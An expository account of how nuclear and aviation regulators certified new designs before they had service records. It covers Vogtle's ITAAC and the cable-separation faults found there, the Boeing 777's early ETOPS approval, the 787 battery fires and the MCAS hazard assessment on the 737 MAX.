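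Part of the design review for the Vogtle reactors took place during construction. In a few areas, such as safety-related piping and the digital control system's software, the licence contained "design acceptance criteria", which the NRC uses when designers have settled their method but have not finished the design.

### One criterion in three columns

Each ITAAC lists a design commitment, a check and an acceptance criterion in three columns. ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.b, which later caused trouble at Vogtle, concerns the separation of electrical cables. The AP1000's protection system, like the UK EPR's, has four parallel divisions of equipment. If cables from different divisions run side by side, one fire or short circuit could become a common-cause failure.

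The design commitment is to keep the cables of each safety division apart from those of the other divisions and from ordinary cables. Southern Nuclear Operating Company, the licence holder, planned to check this by walking through every room of the nuclear island and inspecting the installed cables and their raceways (the trays and conduits that carry them). The acceptance criterion is that the separation meets the design's requirements, which follow IEEE 384, an engineering standard from 1981.

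An inspector can check most of this with a ruler, without judging whether the required distance is enough to stop a fire. The designers had to judge that, as did the NRC at certification. Other ITAAC measure performance. One requires a flow test of the accumulators, which are pressurised tanks that inject water into the reactor in an emergency.

### Who checks and who reports

Southern Nuclear was responsible for performing every inspection, test and analysis, and it sent the NRC a closure notice for each completed ITAAC. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, which sets out the grounds for its finding, staff read every notice and compared the reported method and result with the wording in the licence. They rejected notices that merely asserted success. Independently verifying that the company had done the work properly was the job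 of inspectors on site and not part of this review.

Inspectors targeted about 37% of Unit 3's ITAAC. Staff chose most of these by scoring how much assurance inspecting each one would provide, so the sample was weighted towards items where a serious construction fault might otherwise go unnoticed. For the other 63%, the NRC relied on the company's notices and on what its own inspections showed about how the company prepared them.

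After an ITAAC was closed, Southern Nuclear had to send a further notice if a repair or new information materially changed the basis for closing it. The company sent such notices for three ITAAC at Unit 3. The NRC could also withdraw its determination if new information suggested that it was wrong (NRC, 2022).

The Unit 3 licence originally contained 875 ITAAC. Southern Nuclear obtained amendments that merged some and removed duplicates, which left 398. The dates and totals below come from the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), the NRC's review of its own work on the project.

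| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure notices the NRC verified | 398 | 364 |
| Company reports all ITAAC complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| NRC finding that allowed fuel loading | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |

The NRC needed only about a week each time because it had been reviewing notices throughout construction.

### Cables too close together at Unit 3

The cable problem began in July 2020, when Southern Nuclear found that the nuts on six battery racks at Unit 3 did not sit properly in their channels. It investigated and concluded that the work instructions had been too general, and that staff who noticed faults had fixed them as "work-in-progress" without reporting them. Because the faults never reached the tracking system, nobody could see a trend.

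Walkdowns in November and December 2020 then produced 57 reports of cables that did not meet the separation requirements. The company's investigation eventually found about 600 discrepancies in 22 systems, including the protection system and the emergency core cooling system. Quality control inspectors had already approved 26 packages of the affected work, dating back to 2019. The company blamed a culture in the construction organisation in which people did not follow or enforce standards. These details come from the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the report of a special inspection that summer.

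The NRC's own inspectors found a related fault on 20 April 2021. Inside switchgear cabinets for the reactor coolant pumps, workers had tied safety cables to ordinary ones, although the design required at least one inch between them horizontally and vertically. Southern Nuclear then checked all eight of those cabinets and the eight used to shut down the reactor, and found separation faults in all sixteen. An electrical disturbance in an ordinary cable could have spread to the shutdown equipment. Because the installation faults affected all four divisions, which were designed to be independent, the NRC treated them as a potential common-cause failure.

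The NRC rates construction findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing significance. In August 2021 it provisionally rated the company's failure to find and correct the raceway faults promptly as white, and the cabinet fault as above green. In November it rated both white, meaning low to moderate safety significance, and increased its oversight of Unit 3. The faults posed no immediate danger because the reactor contained no fuel.

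Southern Nuclear inspected the nuclear island room by room, putting up scaffolding and lifting tray covers where necessary. Crews rerouted or refitted cables where they could, and engineers designed separator clamps and used insulating tape for some of the rest. The company also retrained electricians and quality control staff. NRC inspectors examined a sample of the repairs and closed both white findings in March 2022. But on 21 June, six weeks before the finding that allowed fuel loading, the NRC identified inadequate cable separation at four valves, this time under the cable ITAAC itself, and rated the fault green.

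The episode is good evidence for inspecting the finished plant, since no review of the drawings could have found these faults. The regulator depends on the company's own checks for most of the plant, which is a concern because quality control here had approved faulty work for more than a year.

The NRC's inspectors also concluded that the company's first search had been too narrow, because it concentrated on separation covered by ITAAC and overlooked panels and junction boxes. They determined that the cabinet fault did not affect any ITAAC. If so, Southern Nuclear could have met every ITAAC criterion with safety cables still tied to ordinary ones in the equipment that shuts the reactor down. The inspectors caught the fault because their programme also covered general construction quality. Of their 121 findings at Unit 3, the NRC linked 64 to ITAAC and rated all of those green. Both white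 findings fell outside that group, partly because the special inspection had excluded ITAAC from its scope.

### The first evidence from operation

Before loading fuel, crews test individual pumps and valves and then run much of the plant together. In hot functional testing, heat from the reactor coolant pumps brings the water in the main circuit to operating temperature and pressure. The testing took 94 days at Unit 3 and 42 at Unit 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. A failure at this stage can damage equipment and injure workers, but it cannot release radioactive material from the core because no fuel has been loaded.

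After fuel loading, operators start the chain reaction at very low power and compare the reactor's behaviour with the designers' predictions. They then raise power in steps, running tests and resolving any discrepancies at each step before going higher. The hazard also rises gradually, because the radioactive products that make a used core dangerous build up as the reactor runs and keep producing heat after it shuts down. An error found at low power is therefore much less dangerous than the same error found at full power. Southern Nuclear reported that it had finished start-up testing at Unit 3 on 28 July 2023, almost a year after receiving permission to load fuel, and announced commercial operation three days later.

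These tests are the first direct evidence of operating effectiveness, but they cannot always reproduce the conditions that matter. One ITAAC required opening and closing the valves that rapidly lower the reactor's pressure in an emergency, under "pre-operational" conditions that nobody had defined. Nist and Lopez-Santiago noted that a test at full operating pressure would have blown the contents of the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure, into the containment building. The plant can also pass every start-up test with cables too close together, because the distance between them matters only in a fire or short circuit.

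Some controls produce nothing to test until the plant has been running for a while. The NRC's procedures for inspecting maintenance programmes required samples of the programmes' results, so inspectors could not finish until the plant was operating. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommended leaving such samples to the ordinary oversight of operating reactors. An auditor who can give only a Type 1 report on a new control has the same problem.

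Someone also has to record what goes wrong. Two monitors of the project, one of them an official of Georgia's utility regulator, testified that staff had several times failed to file a report when something unexpected happened in a test, according to ENR, an engineering trade magazine. During a test of two condensate pumps in late 2019, staff heard a loud bang and saw a pipe move. If nobody writes down such an event, the test records will show no sign of trouble.

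NRC inspectors also spent about seven years observing AP1000 construction and testing in China, including start-up tests at the Sanmen plant, where engineers carried out tests required only for the first plant of the design. This is close to the best evidence a similar system can provide, but it was little help in judging how well workers in Georgia had installed their cables.

### Paperwork, and a design that might be wrong

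Critics of fixed criteria can point to a lot of wasted effort at Vogtle. One ITAAC required the containment's coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch measured 99.88, so the company had to justify its use in a report that the NRC reviewed. The accumulator test specified nitrogen, and Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment and an exemption to use compressed air, which was technically acceptable.

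By August 2023 the NRC had dealt with 195 amendment requests for the two units. The average review time rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 days in 2016, but reviews became faster after managers set targets. In *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association), Nichol (2022) asked for a quicker process for changes with minimal safety significance.

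Nist and Lopez-Santiago accepted much of this. The NRC had already introduced a category of minor findings and a fast track for simple amendments, under which it handled two requests in 46 and 63 days. They recommended that future criteria specify only the critical elements of a test, allow a suitable range of values, and generally focus on performance. They rejected Southern Nuclear's suggestion that ITAAC should not duplicate existing regulations, because part of the legal purpose of ITAAC is to show that the plant complies with regulations.

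Loose wording also causes trouble. Southern Nuclear read an ITAAC on controlling the access of people and vehicles as requiring only an inspection of how the barriers were arranged. The NRC insisted that the barriers also had to work, and the company eventually tested them. When a criterion is vague, a company under schedule pressure can choose the easier check. This is an argument for setting tolerances and defining terms before anyone sees the result.

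The harder part of the objection is that the design itself may be wrong. If one inch were too little separation, a plant with exactly one inch everywhere would still pass. Performance criteria offer some protection, because an accumulator that delivers too little water fails its test whether the fault is in the design or the pipework. The amendments also show that a company can change the design after licensing, but someone has to notice the error first, and checking that the plant matches the design is a poor way to find it.

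Nist and Lopez-Santiago concluded that the NRC had achieved its safety mission because its reviews and inspections gave reasonable assurance that the plants matched their approved designs. This conclusion is about construction and assumes that the designs were rightly approved. It is also the agency's assessment of its own work, supported by a list of what staff did but no estimate of how many faults they missed.

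In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The agency can write new rules that change how companies word and report ITAAC and how many its inspectors examine, but it cannot abolish the finding it must make before a reactor operates, because Congress required that finding in the Atomic Energy Act.

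## The Boeing 777, approved for long flights over water without service experience

Aviation regulators can often wait for an operating record, because an airline can fly a new aircraft over land for a year or two before sending it across an ocean. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally required such a record before it let a twin-engine airliner fly far from any airport. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for these routes before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger. The FAA published its reasons in advance and later published the failures that followed, so readers can compare the two.

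### Why twin-engine aircraft needed a record

Under American rules, a twin-engine airliner needed FAA authorisation to fly a route that took it more than one hour from an adequate airport. The industry calls these flights ETOPS, for extended range operations with two-engine airplanes. If one engine stops, the crew must divert to an airport using the other engine, and a longer diversion gives that engine more time to fail.

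From December 1988, FAA advisory circular AC 120-42A described how to qualify for diversions of up to 120 or 180 minutes. For 120 minutes, the world fleet with a given combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service, with each hour of flight counting once per engine. For 180 minutes, it also needed a year of reliable 120-minute operation. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns could be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes, according to *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013), an article in the Journal of Air Law and Commerce.

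At the stricter rate, an engine stops about once in 50,000 hours. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both engines stop on about one flight in 52 million. As with the UK EPR's two computer systems, even a small share of common causes would make a double failure much more likely. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as the same servicing mistake on both, both engines would stop on about one flight in 3 million.

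The service period also gave the FAA evidence about maintenance and crew procedures. Designers already predicted failure probabilities through analysis and testing, but in the FAA's experience some problems appeared only in airline use.

Boeing's customers did not want to wait the roughly two years in service that the 777 would have needed to qualify for 180-minute approval. Its rivals, the three-engine MD-11 and the four-engine Airbus A340, could cross the Pacific as soon as an airline took delivery. Boeing applied for certification of the 777 in June 1990 and proposed that the FAA grant 180-minute approval along with certification. Two engine manufacturers had earlier proposed approval at entry into service. Neither engine had met expectations, although one had a very low shutdown rate at first.

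### Five substitutes for service

The FAA responded with special conditions, which are rules it writes for one aircraft when the general rules do not cover a novel feature. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), issued on 18 May and effective on 1 July, had five elements, none of which the FAA considered sufficient alone.

The first element was design for reliability. Existing rules required aircraft to be able to keep flying safely after an engine failure, so preventing engine shutdowns had not been a major design objective. Boeing now had to design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent shutdowns. It set a shutdown "budget" and required that no component's expected contribution exceed its share.

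The second element, "lessons learned", addressed known causes of shutdowns and diversions. For each important system, Boeing had to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems on its earlier aircraft, along with the experience of its suppliers and, where possible, other manufacturers. It then had to identify a specific correction for each problem, such as leaving the troublesome part out of the design. The FAA expected that removing the known causes would leave some margin for unforeseen ones.

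The third element was testing, partly to prove that those corrections worked and partly to find new faults:

| Test | Failures it was meant to expose |
|---|---|
| 3,000 simulated flights on the ground for one engine of each type, with its casing and attached equipment | Faults that develop through repeated use |
| Vibration test of the complete installed engine | Resonances that could break parts or fluid lines |
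| 3,000 cycles for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies backup electricity | Loss of backup power during a diversion |
| 1,000 flights by one aircraft for each engine type, imitating airline service | Faults that appear at take-off, in the climb or at altitude, and servicing errors |
| At least 500 of those flights with a heavily used engine | Effects of altitude on an aged engine, which a ground test cannot reproduce |

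The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because, on aircraft approved under the old procedure, 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns had appeared by then. Flight International reported that the test represented almost four years of airline service for the Rolls-Royce engine.

The 1,000 flights also tested the maintenance procedures. Crews had to operate and maintain the test aircraft using the recommended manuals, without special engineering allowances, so that a wrong or confusing instruction would cause trouble before an airline relied on it. Boeing needed a separate programme to detect and correct maintenance and flight-crew errors.

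For the fourth element, demonstrated reliability, a board of FAA specialists looked for signs of an immature design by comparing the kinds and frequency of failures in testing with those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. If a serious problem required a major redesign, the FAA would delay approval or allow only a shorter diversion, unless the board accepted evidence that the correction worked.

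The last element was a tracking system meant to catch problems the other four had missed. Boeing had to report every problem that could affect ETOPS safety and, before approval, correct those found in testing. It then had to keep reporting for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service, as many as the old procedure required before approval. Over that period, a test engine had to accumulate cycles faster than any engine in the fleet, so that age-related faults would appear on it first.

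### No shutdown rate to meet

The special conditions did not include the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. One commenter on the draft asked the FAA to keep the limit and to require Boeing to show compliance with adequate statistical confidence. The FAA replied that a certification programme was too small to provide such confidence.

The FAA was right about the statistics. By the rule for failure-free testing, showing a rate below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. If the 1,000 flights averaged two hours, the plane's two engines would accumulate 4,000 engine-hours. Engines that shut down ten times as often as the standard allowed would still have a 45% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown.

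The FAA argued instead that components usually fell short of their predicted reliability because of basic faults in design or manufacture that more extensive testing could have revealed, and that random breakdowns contributed little. It added that aircraft with few design problems during certification had generally had fewer in service. This is a good reason to test thoroughly, but the FAA based its confidence on "several recent" combinations of aircraft and engine, a small sample.

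### Objections from commenters, Europe and pilots

Seven commenters, whom the FAA did not name in its reply, responded to the draft. Two opposed 180-minute approval without some airline service. One of the two would have allowed 120 minutes at certification and 180 minutes after a set number of engine-hours. The threshold was 20,000 hours for an engine derived from existing technology and 50,000 for a new one. The FAA answered that the five elements together made up for the missing service, and that the industry had never agreed on how to tell a derivative engine from a new one.

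Another commenter argued that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever entered service with stable reliability at the 180-minute level. The FAA pointed to the Airbus A320. Its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours after four months, seven times the limit, and took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the early rate was high because the fleet had flown so little that a single shutdown in about 7,000 hours was enough to produce it. This is a fair defence of the A320, but it also means a few months without a shutdown would have been weak evidence of reliability.

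Europe's regulators were more cautious. In May 1995 Norris reported in Flight International that the Joint Aviation Authorities had said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at entry into service. For the version with General Electric engines, they wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before granting 180. Ron Woodard, president of Boeing's airliner business, replied that Boeing believed it had done everything needed for the full 180 minutes. European operators had to keep to 120 minutes for a year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*.

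A 1987 study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the agency for not making airlines practise diversions on one engine, so passengers might be on board the first time a crew flew such a diversion. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American pilots' union, had to use a freedom of information request to get the study released. The 777's test programme partly answered the study's criticism by including engine shutdowns in the air and a three-hour flight on one engine.

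Pilots and Airbus also objected when airlines later sought 207-minute diversions for the 777 over the North Pacific, though by then the aircraft had a service record. FlightGlobal reported that ALPA gave conditional support while American Airlines' pilots resisted. According to Doyle, an Airbus manager complained of "ETOPS by stealth", but the company denied trying to protect sales of the four-engine A340.

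### The first years in service

United Airlines flew the last 90 of the 1,000 test flights as a simulated airline operation, ending on 3 May 1995. The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version for 180 minutes on 30 May, and it entered service in June. Approval of the General Electric version was originally due in December 1995, but its 1,000 flights did not begin until 30 March 1996, according to FlightGlobal.

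The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the 1994 rules, reviewed the results. All three engine types went at least one year without a shutdown, but other problems appeared sooner. In October 1995, about four months after the 777 entered service, one with Pratt & Whitney engines diverted because an engine was low on oil.

| Engine | 180-minute approval | Peak shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours (12-month average) | In-flight shutdowns the FAA listed |
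|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | 30 May 1995 | 0.018, October 1996 | 2 |
| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021, July 1998 | 5 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016, December 1997 | 2, one of them during take-off |

The FAA had aimed for the same reliability it previously accepted on the basis of service experience, and the rates are close to that. It wrote that the rates stayed within the 0.02 standard, although the GE90 exceeded it slightly for one month. However, the rates are based on few shutdowns. The Pratt & Whitney peak reflects two shutdowns in roughly 110,000 engine-hours, which is statistically compatible with a true rate almost three times the standard.

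The FAA had also wrongly predicted that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes" of shutdowns. After approval, it found significant design problems on every engine type and listed 24 shutdowns, diversions and other events. Five of them affected Pratt & Whitney engines in the year to October 1996. If all five had ended in a shutdown, the rate would have been about 0.045, more than twice the limit. For two years the FAA worried that its new process had failed.

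At least four of the nine shutdowns came from mistakes in maintenance or installation. In August 1996 a crew shut down an engine because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during a fleet-wide upgrade. Six weeks later the same problem caused another shutdown. Such a mistake is especially worrying on a twin-engine aircraft because a mechanic can repeat it on the second engine.

Many of the design faults had shown signs during testing. After the 3,000-cycle runs, the engine makers took their engines apart and recorded the state of the parts. They classed some unusual conditions as minor deviations, so nobody had to investigate how these might develop. Some of them later led to shutdowns or diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the early failure modes. It had assured a commenter in 1994 that every engine would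 get a complete inspection, but the special conditions did not require one or set a criterion for which damage mattered.

### The 737 that passed its tests

Boeing also wanted early approval for the next version of its smaller 737, but without the full 1,000-flight test. The FAA refused because the 777's results were not yet in. Boeing carried out most of the other elements anyway, including the 3,000-cycle engine test. The FAA then agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000.

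The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, at about 30,000 hours, and there were five more by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the limit of 0.05. Aircraft were entering service so quickly that new problems appeared before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. The FAA granted approval about a year after entry into service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and the shutdown rate had fallen to 0.020.

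This was foreseeable from the formula for failure-free testing. Thirty thousand hours without a shutdown rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.1 per 1,000 hours, and the 737's peak was below that. In 2003 the FAA accepted that, although failures in testing can show that a design is not ready, a lack of failures does not show that it is. It therefore described problem tracking as the "catch-all". Tests and design reviews had to make the aircraft reliable enough for prompt reporting and correction to fix the remaining problems.

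### From one aircraft to a general rule

The FAA revised the 777's special conditions in October 2003, with the support of all four commenters. Engine makers now had to dismantle the engine completely after the 3,000-cycle test and analyse whether any abnormal condition could lead to a shutdown (Federal Register, 2003). The 1,000 flights were no longer compulsory. Only 91 of each original thousand had lasted two hours or more, so they showed little about faults that develop on long cruises, such as trapped water freezing. Boeing instead had to show that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions. Norris reported that this took 38 flights for the new 777-300ER, including eight stretches of more than 330 minutes on one engine.

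The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) moved ETOPS from advisory circulars and special conditions into the general regulations. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the manufacturer of a twin-engine aircraft can now choose among three methods. One still requires 250,000 engine-hours of service, which the FAA may reduce if other factors compensate. Another is the early method, first used for the 777, and the third combines the two. The FAA had noted in 2003 that the service method may be cheaper for an aircraft that airlines buy in large numbers, because tracking and correcting every problem in a fast-growing fleet takes a lot of work.

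The early method depends on a new aircraft having close predecessors. Boeing could list past failures because earlier jets had produced a long record of them. One commenter had warned in 1994 that such a list becomes less useful as a new design departs from the old ones, and that it doesn't help with new technology. The FAA agreed that experience stops being relevant at some point, but replied that the special conditions required separate tests of new technology and that some lessons apply to any design, such as shaping connectors so that nobody can swap them.

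The design also has to stay stable. Boeing had to run the main tests on the configuration it wanted certified, and the FAA let more powerful versions of the engines rely on those tests only because the hardware was similar, with smaller tests of the changes. The tracking system also depends on aircraft normally surviving the shutdown of one engine. Engineers could therefore learn from each early failure and correct the fleet before two engines failed on the same flight.

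In December 2011 the FAA approved several versions of the 777 for diversions of up to 330 minutes. By then, according to Boeing (2011), its twin-engine jets had made more than 7 million ETOPS flights since 1985.

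## The Boeing 787 battery and the 737 MAX, approved on assumptions that failed

Few airliners get early approval for long flights, as the 777 did, but every airliner has systems that regulators approve before those systems have a service record. In a system safety assessment, the manufacturer describes what would happen if each system failed and argues that the worst failures are rare enough. The FAA accepted such assessments for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries and the 737 MAX's flight controls, but a central assumption in each was wrong. Two 787 batteries failed within nine days in January 2013, though no one died. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

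### From severity to permitted probability

The safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned, and assign each outcome a severity class. Each class has a maximum allowed average probability of failure per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
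| Major | Safety margins shrink or the crew's workload rises significantly | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Margins shrink greatly, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft is lost, with multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers then look for the causes of each failure. In a fault tree, they work down from the dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start with each part and trace the effects of the ways it could fail. They combine the failure rates of the parts and compare the result with the permitted figure.

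The class also determines how much redundancy the design needs. Under the guidance manufacturers follow, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, so a function in the top class cannot depend on one sensor. In a lower class, one sensor may be enough if it is reliable. Software in a higher class needs a more rigorous development process, and reviewers spend more time on it.

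A mistake in the class affects every later step. If engineers rate a catastrophic failure as major, their target is 10,000 times too loose, and they may leave out the second sensor. The fault tree's arithmetic can still be correct, because it uses the class as an input.

### Nine conditions for a new kind of battery

Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that the 787 would use large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA had written its battery rules for older types, and in a 2006 paper it noted that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone to *thermal runaway*, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose heat. The liquid inside the cells can also burn.

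In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions for the 787's batteries. Boeing had to keep cell temperatures and pressures safe during charging and discharging, and rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". It also had to prevent escaping gases from building up to hazardous quantities and escaping fluids from damaging nearby equipment. The installation had to meet the fire rules for flammable fluids and withstand the most heat the battery could produce in a short circuit. The remaining conditions covered automatic control of charging, a warning to the crew when the charge was too low, and maintenance.

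The pilots' union ALPA, the only commenter, said that a fire from these batteries was unacceptable in any situation and asked for a way to put one out in flight. The FAA replied that it intended its requirements to prevent such fires, and it left them unchanged. The requirements were sound, and their conditions on runaway heating and short circuits covered what went wrong in 2013, but Boeing still had to produce evidence that the battery met them.

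### One nail through one cell

The 787 has two identical batteries with eight cells each. The main battery powers selected equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit. Boeing had overall responsibility for certifying them. It hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to design and make the batteries.

*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that Boeing's hazard assessment listed two dangers, smoke with fire, which it rated catastrophic, and smoke without fire, which it rated hazardous. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it required protection that would keep overcharging below one event in a billion flight hours. It rated a short circuit inside a cell as hazardous rather than catastrophic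 because it assumed that the damaged cell would release smoke but would not set off its neighbours.

The main evidence for that assumption was a test by GS Yuasa in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and released smoke, and the cells next to it got hotter but did not vent. The NTSB found several weaknesses in this test. GS Yuasa ran it at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, about 10 to 15°C, although the battery was rated for use up to 70°C. The battery was a preproduction version, and its case was not grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. The companies said they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB found no records of them.

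Even a perfectly realistic test would have proved little. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, and the target for fire was once in a billion. Meeting that target meant that no more than one venting in 100 could spread and start a fire. Boeing had a record of one test, but by the rule for failure-free testing, it takes 299 tests without a spread to show this with 95% confidence.

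There were also warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other had then overcharged. In July 2009 a single cell vented during a test of the electrical system. The neighbouring cells did not fail, but the NTSB did not accept this as support for the nail test, because the 2009 test was not designed to show whether a failure would spread.

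The prediction of one venting in 10 million hours came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Each battery has eight cells, so 14,000 cells running continuously for two years without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence, if conditions on an aircraft matched those in industrial use. The NTSB found no documented analysis showing that they did. For example, industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, and they may be charged and discharged differently.

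### Two failures in 52,000 hours

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, shortly after the passengers had left. A mechanic found flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. One cell had short-circuited, and the heat had spread to the other seven. On 16 January the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet, and regulators elsewhere grounded the 787s in their countries.

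The world fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, so two events meant one per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to measure a rate accurately, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events by then was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. Even the lowest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is nearly 70 times the rate Boeing predicted.

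Later tests showed why the 2006 nail test had been reassuring. When the NTSB and a testing laboratory repeated it at 70°C, the failure spread to every cell. Japan's investigators repeated it on three batteries. The failure spread in the two that were grounded and connected as on the aircraft, one of them at only 30°C. In the ungrounded battery, also at 30°C, the failure did not spread, as in 2006. The NTSB also found that the cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C, below the maximum operating temperature, which Boeing had taken from an older type of battery.

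After visiting GS Yuasa's factory, the NTSB was concerned that the batteries might not match their approved design. Welding produced metal debris, and the final inspection could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside a cell, either of which could cause a short circuit. The FAA had never audited the factory before the fires. It regarded the battery as a redundant system, so its procedure for choosing suppliers to evaluate did not select GS Yuasa.

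### What Boeing and the FAA's reviewers missed

The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this flaw. Boeing's assessment assumed that a failure would stay in one cell but didn't say so, so a reader wouldn't have known to challenge the assumption. The draft guidance Boeing said it was using advised extra caution in the analysis or the design when an important assumption could not be fully justified. Boeing could have followed this advice by assuming that the whole battery would burn and building a container to hold the fire.

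The FAA's engineers and Boeing's reviewers read the assessment, but neither had a document that linked each special condition to the assumptions behind it, the resulting design requirement, and the test that would show compliance. The NTSB concluded that the lack of such a document probably contributed to the FAA's failure to require a thermal runaway test. Anyone who looked for the test supporting the condition on uncontrolled heating would have found that it was missing.

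In a more cautious redesign, Boeing added insulation between the cells, narrowed the voltage range, and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry gases out of the aircraft. The 787 returned to service in April 2013. The accident summary *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* records another main battery failure in January 2014, on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate. The enclosure matters more than any new prediction of how often cells fail, because it protects the aircraft even if the engineers are wrong again.

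In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team reported that the 787 was "soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. That may be a fair description of the aircraft as a whole, but not of the original battery. Both organisations were also reviewing their own work.

### MCAS, from a small correction to a large one

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

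Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it activated only when sensors showed both high acceleration and a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. The controls have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration requirement, because a slow approach to a stall happens in unaccelerated flight. After that change, a reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

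Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unwanted activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how Boeing met the hazardous target of one failure in 10 million hours. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The panel considered this a misuse of a figure meant for choosing flight tests. The major rating therefore set a stricter limit than the hazardous one, at one failure in 100,000 hours. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the target would have been one in a billion hours, and relying on a single sensor would have been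 prohibited, however reliable the sensor was.

### The four-second pilot

The ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly within four seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

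With the original limit, how quickly the pilot responded hardly mattered, because the stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second and would stop at 0.6 degrees, after about two seconds. With the new limit, it could keep moving for more than nine seconds. The four-second assumption became critical to safety when Boeing enlarged the function, and it should have been tested then. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic.

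The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond. The panel cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

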